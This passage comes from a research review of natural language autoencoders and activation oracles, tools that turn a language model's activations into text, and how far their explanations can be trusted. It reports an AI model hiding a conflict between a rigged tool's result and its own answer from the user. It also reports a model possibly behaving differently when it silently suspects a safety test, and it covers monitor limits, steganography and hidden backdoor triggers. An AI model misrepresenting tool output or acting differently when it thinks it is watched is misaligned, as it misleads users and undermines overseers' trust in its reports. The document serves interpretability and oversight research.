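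Some explanations look impressive. For a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the explanation for Gemma 3 27B included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some wrong numbers. Most explanations were less clear than this one. The results below are for Gemma on the 123 easiest problems.

| What the explanation contained | Before 45 correct answers | Before 78 wrong answers |
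|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere in the text | 84% | 47% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% |

The pattern is also consistent with the verbalizer making up the steps. The verbalizer is a language model that can do some maths, so if it recovers the problem and a likely answer from the activation, it can fill in plausible steps between them. This is easier when the answer is right. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations from the problem text alone. The reconstructor did as well with the best of ten invented explanations as with the real one, but it usually did worse with a single invented explanation.

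An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B raised the same suspicion more strongly. Given the activations over the problem text, it produced neat worked solutions that ended in the correct answer, and it did so about as often on problems Qwen had got badly wrong as on others. The oracle was apparently solving the problems itself instead of reporting on Qwen.

Hu and Greenblatt also checked whether the reconstructions are precise enough to carry such details. They varied the price of a can of soup in one problem and compared each NLA's reconstructions with a constant guess, the average direction across the variants. The constant guess was closer to the actual activations for all three models. Gemma's NLA still captured some of the difference between prices, but Qwen2.5's seemed to capture none.

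Editing the explanations gave no firmer evidence. Gemma answered 561 to a question about powers of two, and the explanation suggested that it was treating the task as finding a pseudoprime, which 561 is. The researchers rewrote that part of the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Gemma with the difference between the two outputs. Gemma then answered correctly. But across 65 problems chosen as promising, the edit written for the problem corrected 11 answers, and an edit taken from a different problem corrected 10. Changing the activation in almost any direction may be enough to change an uncertain answer.

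The activations may not have contained much for the NLAs to describe. The NLAs take activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. At that layer, simple probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1", while at the last layer they were about 80% accurate. Hu and Greenblatt conclude that these open NLAs can possibly surface internal reasoning, but not reliably. They would like to see the test repeated on NLAs for frontier models, which might reconstruct activations better.

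### What does not get into words

The soup and slope problems are examples of a more general one: readers cannot trace a claim back to the part of the activation that prompted it. Anyone can recompute the direction and strength of a sparse autoencoder feature, but a verbalizer is as opaque as the model it describes. If an explanation of the Dallas activation gives "Austin" as the next word, the activation may already have contained "Austin". It may also have contained only "Texas" and "capital", with the verbalizer inferring "Austin" from geographical knowledge it shares with its parent model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this kind of inference the most worrying possibility.

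An explanation also describes a state at one point rather than a process. It might mention Tuesday, but it won't show that a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, or which calculation it performs on them. It also doesn't show how layers combine information, which attribution graphs are at least meant to show. However, a verbalizer isn't restricted to weighted sums, so it could in principle read information that linear probes and sparse autoencoders miss.

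Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when other techniques can detect it. The researchers call this concern speculative, and it didn't hinder their own investigations.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports experimental evidence of something close to this. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then trained oracles on the copies' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with other secret words and 35% for oracles trained on copies with the same secret word. Linear probes could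 still find the word inside this last group of oracles, which had learned not to say it.

One possible reason is that a word present in every training activation never helps an oracle distinguish one right answer from another. If so, NLAs could have the same weakness. The constant in the reconstructor's affine map can supply whatever all the training activations have in common, so mentioning it in the explanation doesn't improve the reconstruction. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only oracles, so this is still a prediction for NLAs. The weakness would matter most for a model whose hidden goal is always active.

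## How far written explanations can be trusted

An activation explanation can contain false statements as well as leave things out. Researchers call a false statement a confabulation when it appears as if the verbalizer had read it from the activation. NLAs confabulate often, and a reader can check only some of the statements they produce.

### A real explanation with false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break after it. Some of the explanation was correct and some was made up.

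| Content of the explanation | Check against the prompt |
|---|---|
| Short, playful verse involving a carrot | True |
| A line that will probably end in "rabbit" | Not in the prompt, but Claude usually does end the couplet this way |
| A header reading "Foolish poetry!" | False |
| A request to fix a poem and supply rhymes | False |
| The sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." | False |

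Anyone who has the prompt can catch the last three errors. Anthropic uses the white jacket as its public example of an NLA error, and acknowledges that the same problem could affect claims about a model's reasoning, which are harder to check. The "rabbit" claim is one of these, because it concerns what Claude was about to write. The rest of the poem supports it, but often there is no comparable evidence.

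### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often NLAs confabulate by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into checkable claims and compared them with the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, such as that a passage was about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. It supported only about 28% of claims about entities, such as a named historical figure, and about 24% of claims about details, such as quotations. Haiku sometimes misjudged a claim, so these figures are approximate.

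Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text never mentioned. Such confabulations are harder to spot than random errors because a reader who knows the topic will find them believable.

The team trusts an explanation's themes more than its specifics, and trusts a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens. They tested the rule about recurrence by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim about the final token also appeared at earlier positions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

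Both rules help, but neither is strong. A claim about a theme is still wrong about a third of the time. Recurrence is also weaker than independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same context and the same verbalizer describes all of them. If the verbalizer is biased toward some kind of claim, it will tend to repeat that kind of claim across them. The team tested the rules only on claims about the input text, but also uses them for claims about the model's thinking, where nobody has measured how well they work.

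### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can be false even if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly.

In one example, the first part of an explanation says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, we could delete the second, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would be just as good. An intervention could distinguish these versions, because suppressing a state that softens bad news should make the model blunter.

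Šekrst and Geld accept that words about a state's purpose can sometimes change the reconstruction. But the score then depends on where those words move the reconstructed vector, so a false statement scores as well as a true one if it moves the vector to the right place.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* turns a related point into a short proof. Let *V* be the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, and let σ be a rule that swaps words consistently, for example by exchanging "Texas" and "California" wherever they occur. Now build a new NLA whose verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and whose reconstructor undoes σ before it starts. For any activation *h*, the new reconstruction is

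*R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

which is exactly the old one. The FVE is therefore the same, although anyone reading the new explanations would think the Dallas prompt was about California. It follows that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a human reader learns the truth.

The proof shows what is possible, but better reconstruction and truer explanations may still go together in the NLAs that people actually train. The warm start and the KL penalty both push the verbalizer toward using words in their ordinary sense. Experiments are needed to measure how far the two diverge in practice.

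### An NLA that started from falsehoods

The most direct experiment changed the guesses that Claude writes for the warm start. Researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. They also trained a control NLA on honest guesses, with everything else the same. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the explanations of 1,000 new texts and counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

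| | Honest guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but more than 99% of the false-start NLA's claims were still implausible. The training also made the control's explanations less true than they were after the warm start.

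Such bad explanations probably allow good reconstruction for two reasons. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and the part of an explanation that covers the last token matters most for reconstruction. When the researchers trained another NLA on only that part of each honest guess, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If texts about one subject reliably lead to one kind of false claim, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the claim. Such a pattern would be a looser version of the word-swapping in the proof.

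NLAs did better in two milder variants. In the first, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every one of Claude's guesses. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the second, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its wording in a way that would be hard to remove. Carthage was still mentioned in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. Training probably removed both additions because the explanations are limited to 150 tokens, so words that don't help the reconstructor waste space.

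The variants suggest that biases in the warm start are more worrying when they vary with the text. Training seems to remove a bias that is the same for every text. There is no reason to expect it to remove a habit of describing certain kinds of passage as deceptive, for example, because that habit can help the reconstructor.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents used in Anthropic's own training run for that model. Even the control was far less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA, with 7.6% of its claims plausible compared with 24% to 64% for the different types of claim above. The judges and instructions differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap. Yet the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more truthful. The results show that training for reconstruction doesn't produce true explanations by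 itself, but we can't infer from them how a frontier NLA would turn out after a false start.

### Evidence that the words carry their ordinary meaning

An NLA's explanations could carry information in their exact wording that the reconstructor uses but a human reader can't see, which is known as steganography. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow over training.

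That is good evidence against a code based on spelling, word order or odd phrasing, but weaker evidence that the explanations are true, because translating a claim into French doesn't change whether it is true. Summarising the explanation or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE a lot, which the team expected because both rewrites take out information. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the drop after removing contradictions suggests that some false claims help the reconstructor.

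The team also found strong agreement between explanations and the SAE features active on the same activation, although features have faithfulness problems of their own. Agreement was hard to measure exactly because explanations tend to be more specific than feature labels. An SAE might have a feature for "Korean history" but none for a particular chronicle, so this check is most useful for the explanations' themes, which were already the more reliable part.

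In a third test, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak guide to whether an individual claim is false. Šekrst and Geld think the pattern fits their argument, since false claims seem to be rewarded for being near the truth. They also point out that confabulation didn't become rarer during training, as it should have if the training signal penalized false claims.

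Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a stricter version of this test on a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with alternatives, one at a time, rather than deleting them, and checked whether reconstruction got noticeably worse. It did for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses a good deal. A related check identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction again held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. It seems to depend much more on the gist of an explanation than on its specific claims.

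Dingeto found private codes in small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output relied on the false wording much less, but still used the true claims.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* applies a similar swap to two public NLAs. A reconstructor built for Gemma distinguished true accounts from false ones as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did when both used explanations from the Qwen NLA. Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points over the swapped-in one on one version of the test with explanations from the Gemma NLA, so the Gemma pair may share some private conventions. It did worse than the swapped-in one on the other version, and this result remains unexplained.

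### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

The best evidence that an explanation can capture something the model uses comes from an experiment that edited one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, Claude always gave an odd number. With it, Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations described even numbers as rewarded and Claude as suspecting a test.

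The researchers then edited the explanation at the last character of the formula, replacing references to reward with references to penalty. They computed a steering vector as the difference between the activations reconstructed from the edited and original versions, averaged over five sampled explanations. They added this vector to Claude's activation at that one token. Claude gave odd numbers much more often than it did without steering, and more often than with a random vector. All its answers were still numbers, so the vector had not simply broken the model.

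The edit only replaced reward with penalty, and Claude had to infer what that meant for its choice of number. This makes the result more convincing than steering a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", where the edited text contains the word the researchers hope to see.

Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. On that reading, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can translate English into activations that Claude responds to, but not that the verbalizer had correctly read a belief about reward. Making the same edit at a token where the activation contains nothing about reward would help test this. If Claude still switched to odd numbers, the switch would be little evidence that the original explanation was correct.

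The behaviour is also fragile. The share of even answers changes with the size of the reward and with small numerical differences in how the model runs, and the team could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

### Telling true accounts from false ones

These tests all measure what affects the reconstructor or the target model, whereas *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests what a reader can learn from the explanations. Qwen2.5-7B processed 96 logged conversations between users and ChatGPT, and its NLA explained one activation near the end of each. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of aspects such as the topic or the user's request. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A different model had to pick the true account using only the NLA explanation.

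Some rivals look wrong even without any evidence, so the judging model also tried the task with an explanation from an unrelated conversation. The result is a gain over that baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With the right explanation, the judge's score was 0.615, compared with a baseline of 0.563, a gain of 12%. When the same judge could read the conversation itself, the gain was 99.7%. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain from explanations was 26%.

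When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the judge's score with Qwen's explanations rose to 0.857. The judge could therefore usually tell from an explanation which conversation it came from, but not which claims about that conversation were true. This is close to what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. The test puts NLAs at a disadvantage because the judge saw only one explanation from one token, while a researcher who reads explanations across a whole conversation has more evidence.

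A second experiment tested whether explanations reveal if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from the conversation. Running the same question without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information.

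### Checking a claim about what a model believes

Running a model again can't verify a claim about its private suspicions. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but the NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Researchers call an unstated suspicion of being tested "unverbalized evaluation awareness". It matters because safety results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test.

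Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasoned that if NLA explanations track suspicion, they should mention it more often in situations that ought to make Claude more suspicious. To test this, they picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A grading model marked the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 explanations referred to one. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

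They then varied the situation in three ways:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The NLA indicated awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software bugs to fix, and on 16% of tests of destructive coding. On ordinary claude.ai conversations the figure was under 1%.
- They steered Claude toward or away from awareness. The steering vector was the difference between activations on a prompt stating that Claude was undergoing testing and activations on a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised NLA-measured awareness and subtracting it lowered awareness.
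- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

Measured awareness was above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its responses. The NLA flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

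The rule flags a transcript if any one of its 50 explanations mentions a test. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the rule would flag about 39% of transcripts. But it flags under 1% of ordinary conversations, so fewer than about 1 in 5,000 explanations there are false alarms. Purely random confabulation therefore can't account for the 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified.

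But confabulations tend to fit the subject of the text, and "benchmark problem" is a natural thing to invent about a text that looks like one. Some explanations mention SWE-bench by name, but this could mean only that Claude recognised the format. This shows the practical importance of Šekrst and Geld's earlier objection that a state tracking only the artificial look of a prompt would pass the same checks.

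The steering experiment partly answers them, because it changes Claude's internal state without changing the prompt. However, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have been describing the vector. In that case, the experiment would still show that an NLA can report a state that resembles being told about a test, but not that Claude was in that state before the steering.

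The method can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. On the blackmail test, NLA-measured awareness was lower than the rate at which Claude wrote that it suspected a test. One reason is sampling. If Claude voices its suspicion in 100 tokens of a 5,000-token response, 50 random tokens will miss that passage about 36% of the time. But sampling doesn't explain the whole gap, because even explanations of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't express it.

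Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested. They considered asking Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but Claude might then notice clues it had missed while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. They hope a verbalizer would be more honest, because it is rewarded for describing the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld answer that a full description may still only identify the state.

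Šekrst and Geld also object that the usual advice to confirm an NLA's findings by other means fails in the cases that matter most, because hidden beliefs and goals have no ground truth in a real model. This slightly overstates the problem, since any of the three manipulations could have moved the measure the wrong way and none did. But Šekrst and Geld are right that a successful test supports a narrower claim than the wording of the explanations suggests.

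### Proposed repairs

The easiest proposal to adopt is a change in how people report explanations. Šekrst and Geld would put the words that identify a state in one field and the claims about what it does in another, with the claims marked as hypotheses until someone tests them. The test could reuse the method of the reward experiment, in which a researcher edits the claim and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether it behaves as the claim predicts. Sorting claims into the two fields would take judgment, and the steering step has the weakness already described, but both would discourage readers from treating fluent prose as a finding.

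A more ambitious option is to reward the verbalizer for true statements. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 rounds of training, after 500 normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text and with four continuations that the target model might have written. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had injected into the activations.

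Training with the reward throughout taught the verbalizer to avoid errors by being vague. One text described an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout described an academic event about Korean language or culture, "likely university setting", which is accurate but less informative. A brief period of training with the reward raised a vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

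Opus 4.8 supplied both the reward and the accuracy scores, so part of the improvement may reflect what that model tends to score highly. Claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, also did not affect the reward. Accuracy about the text may therefore make an explanation look more trustworthy without making its claims about reasoning more reliable.

Zhao and colleagues avoid such claims, since their method answers questions from a reconstruction of the source text. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the model to prefer the better ones, judged on the gist, one detail, and how well the names and numbers matched the original. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about gist and 9.3 on questions about details. On clinical summaries, which were absent from training,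 it invented patients' names far less often than methods trained to answer questions directly.

This works because claims about a source text can be checked exactly against that text. It therefore helps least with claims about how the model interpreted the text, which are the hardest to check.

Dingeto's proposal is to train the target model instead of the tool that reads it. During training, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to make this easy while it learns to predict text:

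loss = ordinary prediction loss + *w* × error of the linear predictors

The weight *w* sets how much readability counts. In the artificial models, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the chosen facts were which words from a set had appeared recently in the text. When a new verbalizer named such words, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without the extra training. With 64 chosen words, any harm to ordinary prediction was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 it was clearly measurable.

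The verbalizer was still wrong more than half the time, and a freshly trained linear probe was a better source. The probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the ordinary model, which had not had the extra training. When Dingeto inserted false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the AUC was still 0.952, but on the ordinary model it fell to 0.508, which is no better than guessing. In effect, the method treats a written explanation as a list of claims to check with a probe.

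The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and the probe had no advantage on other words. The effect wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. A fact can also be readable without being important to the model. When Dingeto altered the chosen content in the activations, the model's behaviour hardly changed. To use the method on a hidden goal, developers would need to know what to look for and have labelled examples before training finished, and in that case an ordinary probe might be enough.

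## Behaviours examined with more than one tool

An NLA's explanation can be false even when its reconstruction score is good, so researchers check it against other evidence. In a few published cases, Anthropic's researchers examined the same behaviour with some combination of feature lists, attribution graphs and written explanations. These are selected successes, so they can't show how often the tools succeed, but they do let us distinguish what each tool displayed from what a person had to infer.

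### The couplet that ends in "rabbit"

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose "rabbit" before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues expected the first.

The researchers built an attribution graph by tracing back from the word "rabbit". Features on the final "it" of the first line contributed to features for rhymes with that sound, which in turn contributed to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. Those contributed to "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme. A feature list for the line break would also have included "rabbit", but in a poem about a carrot that could be just an association. The edges to the later output gave the researchers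 a reason to call it a plan, though this was still an inference because no edge in the graph represents planning.

The researchers then intervened on the model, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. A second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, showed the "rabbit" features promoting phrases that introduce a comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to wording that led up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

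This is strong evidence of planning, since the interventions changed whole lines of the real model's output, but it doesn't show that the model always plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may sometimes improvise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same first line to Claude Opus 4.6 and read the NLA's explanation at the line break. The explanation included invented details, but it repeatedly mentioned a joke or verse ending in "rabbit". The researchers didn't have to interpret labels or follow edges. But the explanation is a forecast of how the verse will continue, and it doesn't state that Claude will use the forecast to choose its words. A similar explanation of the same line break, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, calls a rabbit "the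 obvious answer". Someone good at guessing could write that about the poem even if Claude had planned nothing.

To test for a plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". As in the experiment on rewards for even numbers, they then steered Claude with the difference between the two reconstructions, this time at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

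They also replaced Claude's activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse". The Opus NLA reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through its model, and the plan may have most of its effect at some other layer. Because the graph and the Opus explanation come from different models and layers, they shouldn't count as two confirmations of one result. The Haiku replacement is better evidence that the two methods agree.

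Work on other models shows that a plan found in one model is weak evidence about another. In Gemma 2 9B, *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE feature for words that rhyme with "night" that is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when there is nothing left to rhyme. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feature for the same rhymes is not active at the first line break, and steering the rhyme from that position also fails. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes circuits in which the model uses information from the end of the first line only as it nears the end of the second.

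Information about the rhyme may be present at a position without affecting the output, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as causally active only if replacing its activation with one from a run with a different target rhyme shifts the output substantially toward that rhyme. The failed replacement on Opus 4.6 resembles this test, although an inaccurate reconstruction could also explain the failure.

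### The calculator that returned 492

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to run code to get the answer. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that the user couldn't see tool outputs, but also told the model to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which gave the user a false impression of what the tool had returned.

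Anthropic reports finding features related to bugs and deception in the first analysis. The researchers could not tell from those labels alone whether Claude was lying on purpose, had noticed an error, or was merely processing a situation in which something was false. They investigated the first possibility.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA explanations suggested instead that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and then gone back to that answer rather than using the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this. It had "ends in 91" features on the user's question, before Claude called the tool, and an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but the "ends in 91" features had the stronger effect.

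The labels look odd because models can represent parts of a number separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues also found the model's addition features active in astronomical tables and journal citations, where the next number depended on a sum. An "ends in 91" feature active on the question is therefore a plausible sign that Claude had computed 491, but the reader has to infer the whole number from its last two digits.

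Unlike the explanations, the graph made clear that Claude had not simply ignored the tool. The tool's result did push the output toward 492, but the earlier answer had a stronger effect. The graph also located the earlier answer in the question itself, which rules out the idea that Claude first saw 492 and then corrected it. The graph did not explain why Claude's attention favored its own answer. Neither published account describes an intervention, such as suppressing "ends in 91" to see whether Claude would then report 492, so the evidence is weaker than for the "rabbit" features in Haiku.

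The explanations mentioned deception at the misreported answer and after it, but not before. On the token after "491", the explanation described the assistant as trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". Taken literally, this description is false, because 491 was correct and Claude had instead misrepresented the tool's output. Anthropic calls the model that wrote this explanation an activation oracle, but it takes no questions and writes free text, as a verbalizer does.

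Anthropic also had Claude continue the conversation as the user, and the imagined user asked whether the output was really 491. Together with the explanations and the deception features, this suggests that Claude registered the discrepancy once it had written the number. It doesn't show that an intention to deceive produced the number. The timing is some evidence against such an intention, but explanations leave a lot out, so one could have been present at earlier tokens without appearing in them. The graph is better evidence, because it gives another cause for the 491. But it doesn't explain why Claude also failed to tell the user about the conflict.

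### English prompts answered in Russian

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, a user in distress had written at three in the morning about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

The written explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. Anthropic quotes one for the word "next", according to which the text opened with Russian, and one for "sitting", which described the message as "likely translated from Russian". Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka", the most obvious possible cause, with "champagne".

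The prompt contained no Russian, so a check against the text would count the first of these claims as a confabulation. But the claim was informative about Claude's state. The verbalizer received only the activation at that token, so it could not have taken the idea from the reply, and a mother asleep in the next room doesn't suggest Russia. Judging explanations by whether the prompt supports them can therefore wrongly dismiss statements that are false about the prompt but reveal how the model has misread it.

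The researchers then ran the same analysis on five transcripts in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, searching the explanations for names of languages. In each transcript, the language of the coming reply appeared persistently, long before Claude used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer with a general habit of mentioning foreign languages would not have produced this pattern. However, since all five transcripts contained a switch, they don't show how often the same signs appear before an ordinary English reply.

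None of this identified the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to work out why a model would guess at a user's "real" language. They suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the original language from slight cues and reply in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, although retraining without the faulty data would test it more directly.

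Part of the answer was in the feature list, where an SAE feature for Russia, which promotes words such as "Moscow", became active at "next", the same word where the explanation mentioned Russian. But a reader would have had to pick it out from the other active features, and its label could equally mean that the scene was set in Russia. The phrase "translated from Russian" comes much closer to describing the fault in the data. An activation oracle could have confirmed that Claude took the user for a Russian speaker, but only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

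### An answer Claude kept writing by mistake

During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated one answer but repeatedly wrote another, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. On one geometry problem, it repeatedly calculated an area of 24 but wrote 48. It wrote that it had typed 48 again and that a demon was to blame, then submitted 48 as its final answer.

SAE features for panic and frustration were active during episodes like this, as was one for admitting to slips such as typing errors. These features fit the tone of the text but don't explain why Claude wrote 48. Results from the other tools suggested that the answer was memorised. A written explanation of the activation at a token in the problem statement included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Anthropic also used an attribution graph to trace Claude's "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while Claude was still reading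 the problem.

The training records confirmed this. The problem was labelled with the wrong answer, so training had rewarded Claude more for answering 48 than 24. As in the calculator case, Claude gave the answer that was already present when it read the question rather than the one that arrived later, but this time the earlier answer was wrong.

### Does the text supply the hypotheses?

Based on the calculator case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that researchers use an NLA as a convenient way to generate hypotheses about a behaviour, then test them with other methods that may take more resources, such as attribution graphs.

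The published cases fit this plan only loosely. For the couplet, researchers already had a hypothesis from a graph when they read a written explanation. For answer thrashing, they already suspected memorisation when they turned to the NLA. Even the calculator case differs in Anthropic's earlier account, where researchers found the precomputed answer with the graph and then used written explanations to examine the signs of deception. Language switching is the clearest case of explanations leading researchers to a cause, but they checked that cause by editing a prompt and searching the training data, which did not require a mechanistic tool.

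A more basic doubt is whether anyone needed a tool to think of these hypotheses. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described each of the four behaviours without giving its cause. They asked two older Claude models for their five best hypotheses, ten times each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge which guess, if any, matched the published cause. The table shows in how many of the ten attempts the published cause came first or among the first three.

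| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Even in the worst combination, the published cause was among the first three guesses in 60% of attempts. The language-switching result weakens the case for NLAs most, because unprompted text had seemed most necessary there. A model that can guess "faulty translated data" can also suggest what to ask an activation oracle.

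The test probably overstates the guessers' ability somewhat. People who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and knowing a cause can affect which details a writer includes. Both models finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they can't have memorised it, but that doesn't rule out their having read about the couplet finding, which dates from March 2025. The test also covers only four behaviours, all of which someone had already explained.

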